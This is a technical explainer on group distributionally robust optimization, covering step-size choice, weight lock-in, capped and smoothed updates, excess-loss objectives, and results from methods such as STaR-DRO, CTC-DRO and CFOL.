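In neural network training, T is the number of updates to q, which usually happen once per minibatch. With minibatches of 128, one pass through CelebA takes about 1,270 updates and 50 passes take about 63,600. The Hedge formula gives an η_q of 0.093 for one pass and 0.013 for 50. Training with early stopping should therefore need a larger η_q.

M is harder to choose because cross-entropy has no upper bound. It equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so it is 0.1 for p = 0.9, 4.6 for p = 0.01 and 13.8 for p = 0.000001. Setting M to the largest loss of any example would make η_q needlessly tiny, because group averages are usually much lower. The typical spread of group losses in an ordinary training run is a more useful scale. This spread tends to shrink as the model improves, so a constant η_q moves the weights less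 and less.

Nobody knows D and G for a deep network, so practitioners tune η_θ as in ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues used the highest stable learning rate, which on CelebA was 0.0001 with the usual ℓ2 penalty and 0.00001 with the strong one. At the lower rate, the model takes roughly ten times as many updates to respond to a change in the group weights, which keep changing in the meantime. Changing η_θ is therefore a reason to retune η_q.

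The paper gives no value for η_q. The sample CelebA command in *group DRO*, a public code repository for the method, doesn't set one, so the program uses its default. The command also uses the usual penalty and 50 passes through the data. Under those settings, as the last section showed, group DRO did no better than ERM on the worst group.

### Weights that barely move and weights that lock in

If two groups start with equal weights, the ratio of their weights is exp(η_q × the sum of the gaps between their losses so far). With η_q = 0.01 and a constant gap of 0.5, the ratio is 1.6 after 100 updates, 148 after 1,000, and about 5 × 10^21 after 10,000.

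The same step size can therefore be too small for one run and too large for another. A single pass through Waterbirds takes only 38 minibatches of 128 examples, so with these numbers the ratio would reach 1.2, and the result would hardly differ from training with equal weights.

In a long run, nearly all the weight can collapse onto one group. This can be correct, because at a saddle point only the groups tied for the highest loss have positive weight. But it causes problems when the worst group changes. If the gap between two groups' losses reverses after 10,000 updates, their weights need another 10,000 to become equal again, and for most of that time the model trains almost entirely on the wrong group.

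Rounding can make the neglect permanent. Single-precision arithmetic can't represent positive numbers below about 10^(−45). In the example, the smaller weight rounds to zero after about 21,000 updates, and multiplicative updates can't make it positive again. Storing the logarithms of the weights prevents this but doesn't shorten the recovery.

Extra weight on a group tends to lower its loss and close the gap, which usually prevents lock-in. Lock-in is more likely if the group has noisy labels, η_θ is very small, or the early losses were unrepresentative.

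### Limiting the weights

One remedy is the discount on old losses described earlier, which raises each weight to the power 1 − λ before multiplying it by exp(η_q L_i(θ)). With λ = 0.001 and the numbers above, the ratio of the weights never exceeds 148, however long the run. After a reversal, the weights are equal again within about 700 updates. However, the discount slightly changes the objective. If the losses settle, the weights settle at a softmax of the losses with coefficient η_q/λ, which is 10 here. By the earlier log-sum-exp bound, minimizing the changed objective can leave the worst-group loss up to λ ln m / η_q above the optimum, which is 0.14 for four groups.

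Another remedy is to mix in uniform weights, training the model on (1 − ε)q_i + ε/m. Every group then gets at least ε/m of the weight, and the worst case over q becomes

(1 − ε) × the worst-group loss + ε × the average of the group losses.

This doesn't prevent lock-in, because the underlying q can still become extreme. Mixing uniform weights into the stored q after every update prevents it, but ε must be far smaller. In the two-group example, ε = 0.1 would hold the weights at about 51% and 49%. With ε = 0.0001, the smaller weight levels off near 1% and takes about 800 updates to catch up after a reversal.

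A cap limits the largest weight instead. If no weight may exceed 1/k, the highest possible weighted loss is the average of the k worst group losses. Soma et al. and Zhang et al. both analyze this version as a way to keep a few outlier groups from dominating training. With a cap of 0.5, for example, weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. Computing the capped weights takes only on the order of m log m operations, but the cap also limits how much the weighting can help a group that really is the worst. It doesn't protect the smallest weights either, since the third group's weight can still shrink towards zero as the second group's rises towards 0.5.

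### Cleaner estimates of the group losses

A single mislabelled example can have a very high loss. If it is the only member of its group in a minibatch, a loss of 13.8 multiplies the group's weight by about 4 when η_q = 0.1. Replacing the loss with min(L_i, c) limits the factor to exp(η_q c), which is 1.35 for c = 3. The drawback is that groups whose losses exceed c all get the same update. The clipped loss should be used only in the weight update, because clipping in the model's objective would remove the gradient from the examples with the highest losses.

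A moving average smooths the estimates:

L̄_i ← (1 − ρ)L̄_i + ρ × (the latest estimate of L_i).

Smoothing with ρ = 0.1 cuts the variance of independent errors to about a nineteenth but adds a delay of roughly ten updates. It changes Hedge little, because Hedge already adds up the losses, and the sum of the smoothed losses is nearly the same as the sum of the raw ones. It therefore doesn't prevent lock-in. Smoothing matters more for rules that exponentiate a current estimate, such as the moving-average rule for groups of prompts.

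Updating q once every K minibatches, with losses averaged over all K, also reduces noise. For the weights to change at the same rate, η_q must then be K times as large, and the weights respond to changes in the losses up to K minibatches late.

Both methods help with groups that are missing from a minibatch. The smallest MultiNLI group makes up 0.74% of the training data, so it is absent from 79% of random minibatches of 32. If the code records a loss of zero whenever the group is absent, the group accumulates only about a fifth of its true loss, and its weight could fall even if its loss is the highest of any group. With a moving average, the code can use the last known value instead.

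Stratified minibatches, which contain a fixed number of examples from each group, remove the problem altogether. But they repeat the small groups' examples often. If each minibatch included 32 of CelebA's 1,387 photographs of blond men, each of those photographs would appear about 29 times in the 1,270 minibatches that normally make up one pass. This repetition makes memorization more likely and so increases the need for regularization.

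### Sampling groups or reweighting their losses

As explained earlier, the model can draw groups with probability q_i, or draw them equally often and multiply the gradient by m q_i, which makes it noisier. If every example's gradient has length G, the average squared length is G² with sampling from q and

m(q_1² + … + q_m²)G²

with reweighting. For weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, reweighting gives about twice the value.

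Reweighting is much noisier if the minibatches follow the natural proportions of the data, because the multiplier is then q_i/p_i. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA, so if their weight is 0.7, each of their photographs counts 82 times, and the average squared length is at least 57G².

When groups are sampled from q, those with low weights rarely appear, so their loss estimates go out of date. Zhang and colleagues point out that the weight update and the model update can use different samples. The weight update uses the loss on one example from every group, while the model update uses a single example from a group drawn from q. Each round then needs m loss evaluations but only one gradient.

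### STaR-DRO

Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, combined several of these remedies and also tested removing some of them. They fine-tuned language models to mark relevant passages in messages between patients and clinicians. The models also gave each passage a code, such as one for shared decision-making, and a more specific sub-code. The nine codes were the groups. The training set had only 448 messages, or 1,268 sentences, and the two most common codes accounted for over 65% of the labels.

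Each update has four steps:

1. Update a moving average of each code's loss. The coefficient ρ falls from 0.3 to 0.03 during training.
2. Divide by the average over the codes in the minibatch, so that 1 means average difficulty. Call the result a_i, and set it to 0 for absent codes.
3. Replace q_i with max(0, q_i^(α−1) + (α − 1)η_q a_i − c)^(1/(α−1)), where c makes the weights sum to 1.
4. Multiply the code's training loss by 1 + (U − 1)e_i^0.75, where e_i = max(0, (m q_i − 1)/(m − 1)).

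Step 3 is mirror ascent with a Tsallis regularizer. It approaches the multiplicative update as α approaches 1, but for α above 1 it can set weights to exactly zero. Step 4 keeps each code's multiplier between 1 and U, and raises it above 1 only for codes with more than an equal share of the weight. Fodeh and colleagues used α between 1.1 and 1.3, η_q between 0.0006 and 0.003, and U between 10 and 30. They started reweighting after the first of three passes, because early losses poorly predict which groups will stay difficult.

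The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for codes and sub-codes on the test messages:

| Llama model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 77.86 / 63.21 | 75.91 / 61.86 | 77.78 / 64.45 |
| 3B | 78.85 / 64.90 | 76.74 / 63.55 | 79.98 / 66.03 |
| 8B | 78.61 / 66.52 | 76.94 / 64.31 | 79.77 / 66.80 |
| 70B | 79.24 / 67.78 | 80.02 / 68.68 | 81.47 / 69.30 |

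Standard group DRO helped the largest model but lowered the scores of the three smaller ones by an average of 1.91 points for codes and 1.64 for sub-codes. STaR-DRO beat ordinary fine-tuning in seven of the eight comparisons and was 0.08 points lower in the other. Fodeh and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

They also tested the 3B model with parts of the method removed. The F1 columns show changes relative to ordinary fine-tuning, and the last column gives the validation loss averaged over the nine codes.

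| Version | Code F1 | Sub-code F1 | Average group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 0.328 |
| Standard group DRO | −2.11 | −1.35 | 0.301 |
| Full STaR-DRO | +1.13 | +1.13 | 0.293 |
| Without bounded multipliers | −0.55 | +0.14 | 0.310 |
| Without the moving average | +0.07 | +0.11 | 0.310 |
| Without rescaling (step 2) | +0.27 | +1.03 | 0.319 |

Standard group DRO lowered the losses but made the labels less accurate. The loss covers every token of the output, including formatting, so it can fall without the model choosing codes any better. The bounded multipliers mattered most for code F1. The experiment didn't test replacing only the Tsallis update with the multiplicative one, so it can't show whether the Tsallis update helps.

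It is also doubtful that the method mainly helped neglected groups. With the default settings, the two most common codes ended with the largest weights, about 0.245 each. For U = 15, that weight gives a multiplier of about 4.4, while any code with a weight of 1/9 or less stays at 1. Step 2 may be partly responsible, because an absent code gains nothing and common codes are present more often. But the common codes also had higher losses after ordinary fine-tuning (0.358, compared with 0.313 for the rare ones), so they may simply have been harder.

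The rare codes' multipliers never fall below 1, but their share of the training loss shrinks because the algorithm divides the weighted loss by the sum of the multipliers. Compared with standard group DRO, STaR-DRO lowered the loss on common codes from 0.332 to 0.309 and left the loss on rare codes almost unchanged, at 0.286.

Fodeh and colleagues also compared the final weights under eight settings. The most aggressive setting put over 94% of the weight on two codes and none on a third. The least aggressive kept all nine weights between 0.093 and 0.113, so the method had little effect. Their rule of thumb is to make (α − 1)η_q proportional to 1/m.

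Their default η_q of 0.003 is far below the 0.14 that the Hedge formula gives for about 850 updates. That is the number of updates in two passes through 1,268 sentences in minibatches of three. But the Hedge guarantee covers only the average model, and a fine-tuning run usually keeps the last one.

### Choosing a value and checking it

One way to find a starting value is to measure a typical gap between group losses in an ordinary run, and then choose η_q so that this gap would produce a weight ratio of 10 within a tenth of the planned updates:

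η_q = ln 10 / (gap × T/10).

For a gap of 0.5, this gives 0.0007 for 50 passes through CelebA and 0.036 for one pass. This is only a heuristic, so it makes sense to try values several times larger and smaller and compare worst-group validation results.

During training, it helps to log each group's weight, training loss and validation loss, and the share of minibatches that contain the group. Fodeh and colleagues also recommend tracking the effective number of groups, exp(H(q)), where H is the entropy. It equals m when the weights are equal and 1 when one group has all the weight. In their default run, it was about 6.4 for nine groups.

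| Pattern in the logs | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number stays near m while the losses differ | η_q is too small for the run | Raise η_q |
| Weights and losses swing back and forth | Weights move too fast for the model | Lower η_q, or update the players in turn |
| The worst group has a tiny weight that recovers slowly | Lock-in | Decay old losses, or mix uniform weights into the stored q |
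| Weights follow how often groups appear | Absent groups count as having zero loss | Use stratified minibatches or carry over the last estimate |
| Weights jump after single minibatches | Noisy estimates or outliers | Clip the losses or update q less often |
| Training losses are near zero but validation losses differ | Interpolation | Regularize more, or update q on held-out losses |
| One group has nearly all the weight and its loss doesn't fall | Label noise, or a loss on a different scale | Cap the weights and inspect the group's data |

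The last pattern can also occur when the algorithm is working correctly and the group is hard. A short test can help tell these cases apart. It trains two copies of a saved checkpoint for a few hundred updates, one with the current weights and one with equal weights. If the group's validation loss is the same in both, the extra weight isn't helping it and leaves less weight for the other groups.

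## What happens when group losses cannot be compared?

The multiplicative update gives more weight to groups with higher loss, whether or not more training would lower that loss. A group's loss may stay high because its labels are noisy, its inputs are long or its task is harder, and no step size fixes this. The same problem can arise when prompts are binned by difficulty, as in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, because the hardest bin may contain prompts that the model can't solve.

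For example, suppose that two groups have losses

L_1(θ) = 0.6 + θ²/2 and L_2(θ) = 0.1 + (θ − 0.8)²/2.

The constants 0.6 and 0.1 are irreducible losses, the floors for groups 1 and 2. Equal weights give θ = 0.4, with losses of 0.68 and 0.18, so each group is 0.08 above its floor. The update still shifts weight to group 1, because its loss is at least 0.18 higher than group 2's for every θ between 0 and 0.8. With η_q = 0.01, the ratio of group 1's weight to group 2's passes 65 million within 10,000 updates. Meanwhile, θ moves towards 0, where the losses are 0.60 and 0.42. At that point group 1 is at its floor and its gradient is zero, but the ratio keeps growing without limit. Compared with equal weights, group 1's loss is 0.08 lower and group 2's is 0.24 higher.

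The algorithm works correctly here, since θ = 0 is the minimax solution. The objective causes the problem, which can arise even when the groups don't conflict, as the noisy-label example in the first section showed.

### Long recordings in speech recognition

This problem is severe in speech recognition, where a common loss is connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The model divides a recording into short frames and, in each frame, assigns a probability to every character and to a blank symbol. An alignment is a choice of one symbol per frame, and it matches a transcript if merging repeated symbols and then deleting blanks leaves that transcript. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all matching alignments.

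Each alignment's probability is a product over frames, so longer recordings usually have higher losses. If one alignment dominates and the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to each symbol in that alignment, the loss is 1.0 for 100 frames and 5.0 for 500.

Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (*CTC-DRO*, 2025) trained models on several languages at once, with each language as a group. Group DRO gave a large weight to Spanish, which had many long recordings, although Spanish was among the languages the models recognized best. Short recordings can also keep a group's weight low when the model performs poorly on it. In one set of languages, the average Min Nan recording lasted 2.6 seconds and had 3.4 characters, while the average Romanian one lasted 12.6 seconds and had 136. After ordinary fine-tuning, one model got 60.8% of characters wrong in Min Nan and 13.3% in Romanian. With group DRO, the Min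 Nan error rose to 86.6%.

Dividing each recording's loss by its length to make group losses comparable made the results worse. On the same languages and model, group DRO's highest error rate was 91.5% when Bartelds and colleagues divided by the number of frames and 170.7% when they divided by the number of characters. The rate can exceed 100% because it counts inserted characters as errors. They say the results got worse because the division also shrinks the gradients of long recordings, which contain the most information. Dividing only in the weight update would avoid that side effect, but the differences in irreducible loss would remain.

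### The smoothed update

Bartelds and colleagues' method, CTC-DRO, makes two changes to group DRO. The first is to match the total length of audio across batches. Each batch contains about 50 seconds of audio from one randomly chosen language, and the algorithm sums the losses in the batch instead of averaging them. It updates the group weights after every language has had at least one batch.

The second change is to the weight update, which becomes

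q_i ← q_i exp(η_q L_i / (q_i + α)) / Z,

where α is a positive constant and Z again makes the weights sum to 1. The larger a group's weight already is, the less it grows. With α = 0.1 and equal losses, a group with weight 0.1 has an exponent 4.5 times as large as a group with weight 0.8. When α is very large, the rule is the ordinary update with step size η_q/α.

To find the objective behind this rule, recall that the exponent in a multiplicative update is η_q times the slope of the weight player's objective. The ordinary weighted loss has slope L_i in the direction of q_i. A slope of L_i/(q_i + α) belongs to

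L_1 ln(q_1 + α) + … + L_m ln(q_m + α).

The logarithm gives diminishing returns to piling weight on one group. At the maximum, shifting a little weight between groups gains nothing, so L_i/(q_i + α) must be the same for every group with positive weight. If all the weights are positive, combining this with the fact that they sum to 1 gives

q_i = (1/m + α) L_i / L_avg − α,

where L_avg is the average of the m group losses. For fixed losses of 0.6 and 0.1 and α = 0.1, the weights settle at 0.93 and 0.07, whereas the ordinary update would send them to 1 and 0.

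In this example, the formula does not hold when α is 0.2 or more, because group 2's weight would be zero or negative. The maximum then puts all the weight on group 1, as in ordinary group DRO. A larger α therefore means less smoothing, even though Bartelds and colleagues call α a smoothing parameter. With six groups, all the weights stay positive in the long run only if every loss is above 37.5% of the average loss when α = 0.1, or above 86% when α = 1.

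We can also work out what the model ends up minimizing. Substituting the formula for q_i into the model's gradient shows that, once the weights have settled at positive values, the gradient points in the same direction as that of

L_avg² + (1 + mα) × (the variance of the group losses).

The method therefore balances the average loss against the spread between groups, instead of minimizing the largest loss. In the example with changing θ and α = 0.1, it settles at θ ≈ 0.21, with losses of 0.62 and 0.27. A difference in irreducible losses still adds to the variance, so the smoothed update reduces the harm but doesn't remove its cause. The earlier convergence guarantee doesn't apply, because its proof requires the two players' objectives to be exactly opposed.

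### Results on 14 settings

Bartelds and colleagues tested CTC-DRO on ML-SUPERB 2.0, a benchmark of 141 languages. They drew five sets of six languages, each with two from the hardest tenth, two from the easiest tenth and two from in between. Every language had one hour of training audio. For the first two sets, they also trained on all available data, up to nine hours for each language and source. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, MMS and XLS-R, on each of the seven datasets, which makes 14 settings. The table shows the character error rate (%) of the worst language.

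| Languages | MMS: ordinary | MMS: group DRO | MMS: CTC-DRO | XLS-R: ordinary | XLS-R: group DRO | XLS-R: CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 60.8 | 86.6 | 56.8 | 64.9 | 78.4 | 57.6 |
| Set 2 | 49.4 | 55.5 | 44.4 | 68.8 | 58.8 | 45.0 |
| Set 3 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 31.3 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 32.2 |
| Set 4 | 24.0 | 21.8 | 18.4 | 29.7 | 25.6 | 24.2 |
| Set 5 | 90.0 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 114.8 | 92.9 | 71.5 |
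| Set 1, all data | 67.5 | 96.3 | 62.8 | 92.1 | 90.8 | 67.5 |
| Set 2, all data | 66.9 | 105.4 | 48.1 | 97.2 | 102.9 | 51.4 |

Group DRO increased the worst-language error in 7 of the 14 settings and the average error in all 14. CTC-DRO had the lowest worst-language error in every setting, with a relative reduction of up to 47.1% from ordinary fine-tuning. It also had the lowest average error in 13 settings, with reductions of up to 32.9%.

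The smaller gains may be noise. Bartelds and colleagues repeated the one-hour experiments on sets 1 and 3 with four random seeds. On set 1, XLS-R's worst-language error fell for every seed, from an average of 76.4% to 58.6%. On set 3, MMS improved by only 0.7 points and XLS-R got 1.5 points worse. They also tuned CTC-DRO over six combinations of η_q and α, but group DRO over only two values of η_q.

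Even where CTC-DRO clearly helped one language, the error sometimes rose for others. For MMS on set 5, the Japanese error fell from 90.0% to 57.5%, while the German error rose from 5.4% to 10.9% and the Hebrew error from 30.2% to 39.2%.

The group weights behaved much as the theory predicts. With XLS-R on set 5, group DRO's weights swung between values close to 0 and 1, and for long stretches nearly all the weight was on a single language. With CTC-DRO, only the weights for German and English ever fell below 0.1, and both languages already had low error rates. Japanese, the worst-performing language, always had one of the two largest weights.

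On set 5, Bartelds and colleagues also removed each of the two changes in turn:

| Version | MMS: worst / average error (%) | XLS-R: worst / average error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.0 / 26.0 | 114.8 / 29.9 |
| Full CTC-DRO | 57.5 / 24.3 | 71.5 / 23.8 |
| Without length matching | 84.6 / 29.5 | 115.2 / 50.6 |
| Without smoothing | 102.1 / 97.9 | 194.2 / 61.4 |

Both parts matter, but removing the smoothing did far more harm than removing the other part. Without smoothing, MMS got nearly every character wrong in every language, much worse than it did with ordinary group DRO. The step size may be part of the reason, because summing a batch's losses instead of averaging them has the same effect on the weights as raising η_q.

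In a larger test with 18 languages and equal data, CTC-DRO cut the worst language's error by about 9% for both models, but MMS's average error rose by 3%.

### Subtracting what no model can avoid

A more direct remedy is to subtract a reference value r_i from each group's loss:

minimize over θ: max over i of [L_i(θ) − r_i].

*On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) calls these values calibration terms. Like the group adjustment of Sagawa and colleagues, they change only the weight update, which uses L_i − r_i in place of L_i. The earlier regret and convergence proofs then apply with the adjusted losses.

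The natural reference is the lowest loss the model could reach if it trained for that group alone. Subtracting this reference from the group's loss gives the excess loss, which measures how much the group's loss rises because it shares a model. In the example, subtracting 0.6 and 0.1 brings the solution back to θ = 0.4.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) analyzes this objective. Its "regret" compares models on one group, whereas a player's regret is measured over many rounds, so *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) calls the first quantity excess risk.

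Agarwal and Zhang show the difference with a small estimation problem. Group 1 always produces the number 0.1, and group 2 produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for both groups, with squared error as the loss.

| Prediction | Loss of group 1 | Loss of group 2 | Largest loss | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
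| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Plain worst-group training picks 0.6. It saves 0.03 on the noisy group, most of whose loss is unavoidable, and costs the other group 0.21.

If one model is nearly the best possible on every group, minimizing the largest excess loss gets close to that model's loss on each group, given enough data. The corresponding bound for group DRO only ensures that no group's loss is much above that model's loss on its worst group. If the lowest achievable losses on two groups are 0.6 and 0.1, the group DRO bound would allow a loss of 0.6 on both.

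The drawback is that measuring the reference values takes m extra training runs, which Słowik and Bottou call "simple but costly". *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* instead trains a separate model for each group alongside the shared one. This avoids a separate stage but still requires maintaining m extra models. For speech, Bartelds and colleagues considered this approach too computationally demanding and knew of no reliable substitute that needed less computation.

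Errors in the reference values also affect the result. If we set group 1's reference to 0.5 instead of 0.6 in the example, the solution moves to θ = 0.275, and group 2's excess loss ends up exactly 0.1 higher than group 1's. Such errors are likely with large networks. If a network can fit every training example, its lowest possible training loss is zero on every group, however noisy the labels are, so subtracting it leaves the group losses unchanged. The references then have to come from held-out data or a simpler model.

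Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, used a simpler model. They trained language models on a mixture of news and Yelp reviews, and an algorithm sorted the sentences into ten topics, which served as groups. News has a higher entropy than reviews, meaning that even a perfect model would find its next word harder to predict. To estimate each topic's entropy, they fitted a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. A bigram model is far from perfect, but the estimates only need to be right up to a constant shared by all topics, which doesn't affect the weights. (DoReMi, a later method for choosing the mix of pretraining text, measures excess loss against a small reference network.)

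When reviews made up 10% of the training text, this method lowered the perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word. With ordinary training, the perplexity on reviews was 43 after training on this mixture and 32 after training on reviews alone, so the method removed about half of the increase caused by adding news. Without the baseline, training focused almost entirely on news and did poorly on reviews when they were a small part of the mixture.

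Słowik and Bottou also prove that any model that minimizes a weighted average of the group losses is a local solution of the calibrated problem for some choice of reference values. If we set each r_i to that model's loss on group i, any nearby model that lowered every L_i − r_i would also lower the weighted average, which is already at its minimum. In the example, we can get any θ between 0 and 0.8 by choosing r_1 − r_2 suitably. Choosing the references therefore means deciding which differences between groups are acceptable, a decision we can't derive from the mathematics.

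### Limiting the weight of any one group

If the reference values are unknown, we can still limit how much weight an outlier group takes. Capping every weight at 1/k, as described in the last section, replaces the largest group loss with the average of the k largest. Soma and colleagues point out that if each example is its own group, this average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst fixed fraction of outcomes.

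After each multiplicative update, the algorithm has to bring the weights back under the cap. The closest permitted weights, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, come from a simple procedure:

1. Sort the weights and set the largest to the cap if it exceeds it.
2. Multiply all the remaining weights by a common factor so that the total is 1.
3. If another weight now exceeds the cap, set it to the cap too and rescale the rest again.

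With a cap of 0.4, weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04 first become 0.40, 0.45, 0.09 and 0.06. The second weight now exceeds the cap, so the final weights are 0.40, 0.40, 0.12 and 0.08.

The cap also slightly reduces the amount of data needed in theory, because the divergence of capped weights from equal weights is at most ln(m/k) instead of ln m. The bound of Zhang and colleagues for drawing one example from every group per round is then of order m log(m/k)/ε² examples. With 100 groups and k = 10, the logarithm is half as large as without a cap.

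Oren and colleagues combined their baseline with a cap on each topic's weight. Because topics differ in size, they set the cap at p_i/β, where p_i is the topic's share of the data and β is the fraction of the data to protect. They filled these caps greedily instead of using a multiplicative update. Suppose that topics with shares of 20%, 70% and 10% have losses of 40, 30 and 60, and that β = 0.2. The hardest topic gets its maximum weight of 0.5, the next hardest gets the remaining 0.5, and the easiest gets nothing. Grouping by topic was essential. When each sentence was its own group, perplexity exceeded 80, because the worst fifth of the data could consist of garbled sentences.

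Choosing k requires only a rough idea of the number of outlier groups. If k = 5 and one group's loss is stuck at a high floor, that group takes a fifth of the weight but contributes no gradient, and the model trains on the next four groups. Five stuck groups would take all the weight, so the cap would no longer help. The cap can also hurt a group that really is neglected, since raising the worst group's loss by 0.3 now counts as an improvement if the next four groups' losses each fall by 0.1.

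Penalizing movement away from reference weights has a similar effect, with a softer limit. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) adds a Kullback–Leibler penalty to stop the weights from collapsing onto one group. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) also has a parameter that controls how far the weights can move from 1/m, and it measures robustness by, for example, the largest group loss on validation data. If the penalty is τ times the divergence from equal weights, the best weights are the softmax from earlier, proportional to exp(L_i/τ). A constant difference d between two groups' floors then multiplies the ratio of their weights by exp(d/τ), however long training runs.

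The remedies give the following results in the example with floors of 0.6 and 0.1:

| Method | What it needs | θ | Losses of groups 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain worst-group loss | only the losses | 0 | 0.60, 0.42 |
| Cap of 0.75 on each weight | a guess at the number of outliers | 0.20 | 0.62, 0.28 |
| Smoothed update, α = 0.1 | a tuned α | 0.21 | 0.62, 0.27 |
| Divergence penalty, τ = 0.5 | a tuned τ | 0.25 | 0.63, 0.25 |
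| Excess loss | the floor of each group | 0.40 | 0.68, 0.18 |

### When the raw loss is the right measure

Plain worst-group loss is still the right target if the loss measures the actual harm and the future mixture of groups is unknown. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, from November 2026, uses it for patients grouped by which medical tests they have had, and treats every weight vector as a patient population that the model might be used on. In the two-group example, θ = 0 keeps the average loss at or below 0.60 for any mixture of the two groups, while the excess-loss solution guarantees only 0.68.

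Subtracting a floor can also hide a fixable problem. A model has less information about patients who have had few tests, so their lowest achievable loss is probably higher. An excess-loss objective treats that disadvantage as given. Słowik and Bottou therefore recommend first finding the best achievable performance for each group and deciding whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they see no point in using DRO until the cause is known, such as too little data or an unsuitable model. In their example, one group's photographs came from bad cameras, and the best solution is to collect better photographs.

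Finally, excess loss can be misleading when one unusual model sets the floor. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three candidate models, where ε is a small positive number (0.01 in this table):

| Model | Loss of group 1 | Loss of group 2 | Largest loss | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Model A fits group 1 perfectly, perhaps by overfitting, so that group's floor is zero. The excess-loss objective then picks model B, while plain worst-group loss picks model C. Model C is arguably better, since it raises group 1's loss by only 0.01 and lowers group 2's by 0.5.

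## Does adaptive weighting raise the accuracy of the weakest classes?

When the groups are classes, each example's label gives its group, so adaptive weighting needs no extra annotation. The most detailed tests of this case come from adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has altered to cause errors. The attack takes repeated gradient steps on the pixels to raise the loss, usually with the total change to each pixel limited to 8/255 of its range. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly after the attack.

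### Why the gaps widen under attack

CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, so inverse-size weights would be equal and change nothing. Yet *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher, 2023) reports that a network trained adversarially on it had a robust accuracy of 74% for the best class and 23% for the worst. *GF-Score* (2026) credits Benz and colleagues with first documenting class gaps of over 30 points.

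Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, attribute the gaps to similarities between some classes. In their network, robust accuracy was 71.9% for ships and 21.2% for cats. Cats resemble dogs, deer and birds, so many cat photographs probably lie close to a boundary with another class. The network can classify such a photograph correctly, but a small change can push it across that boundary. Under attack, their network confused cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs with one another much more often than it confused other classes. Pethick and colleagues also found uneven robust accuracy in networks trained on unaltered images, so they consider the unevenness a feature of the dataset.

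### Class focused online learning

Pethick and colleagues' method, class focused online learning (CFOL), lets the training procedure choose which classes to practise on. With m classes, each round has four steps:

1. Draw a class i with probability r_i = 1/(2m) + q_i/2, which is half uniform and half learned.
2. Draw a random training image from that class, attack it, and take an ordinary gradient step on the result.
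3. Set ℓ = 1 if the model got the attacked image wrong and ℓ = 0 if it got it right.
4. Multiply q_i by exp(η_q ℓ / r_i) and rescale the weights.

The last step is the EXP3 update. Its exponent has a minus sign in the paper, which would reduce the weight of the hardest classes. But the paper's plot of the learned probabilities shows that the hardest classes were sampled most often, so the experiments evidently used a plus sign.

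With ten classes, the uniform half keeps every r_i between 5% and 55%, so no class disappears from training and dividing by r_i multiplies an error by at most 20. Pethick and colleagues set η_q to only 0.000002, but 200 passes through CIFAR-10 contain about 10 million draws. If each draw counts as a round, a steady gap of 0.1 between two classes' error rates makes one weight about seven times the other.

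The table gives average and worst-class robust accuracy (%). CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and STL-10 has ten classes but only 5,000 training images. Class-level CVaR averages the losses of the worst classes, and focused online learning assigns weights to individual examples.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 51.4 / 23.5 | 28.2 / 0 | 36.9 / 5.9 |
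| Class-level CVaR | 51.7 / 24.4 | 28.7 / 0 | 38.6 / 6.5 |
| Focused online learning | 51.1 / 23.7 | 27.2 / 0 | 37.4 / 7.4 |
| CFOL | 50.1 / 32.0 | 25.2 / 4.0 | 37.6 / 12.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the worst class's accuracy rose by 8.5 points and average accuracy fell by 1.3. The CIFAR-100 result is much weaker evidence because each class has 100 test images, so 4% is four images.

Part of the CIFAR-10 gain depends on how the experimenters chose the final checkpoint. The table uses the checkpoint with the best average robust accuracy on held-out data, which puts ordinary training at a disadvantage when the methods are compared on their worst class. When Pethick and colleagues chose checkpoints by worst-class accuracy instead, ordinary training reached 28.6% and CFOL 32.6%. This reduced CFOL's lead from 8.5 points to 4, and I think the smaller figure is fairer.

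Adaptive weighting does seem to raise the accuracy of the weakest classes. Over three random seeds, with the original checkpoint rule, worst-class accuracy averaged 20.7% for ordinary training (standard deviation 2.5 points) and 30.8% for CFOL (5.2 points). Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks that neither method trained on, it was 12.6% for ordinary training and 20.7% for CFOL.

### What the theorem covers

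The convergence theorem for CFOL assumes a mistake bound: whatever sequence of classes the weight player draws, the model's errors over T rounds add up to at most C. Pick n of the T models at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, their average error on the worst class of the training set is then at most

6C/T + √(4m ln(2m/δ)/T) + √(2 ln(2m/δ)/n),

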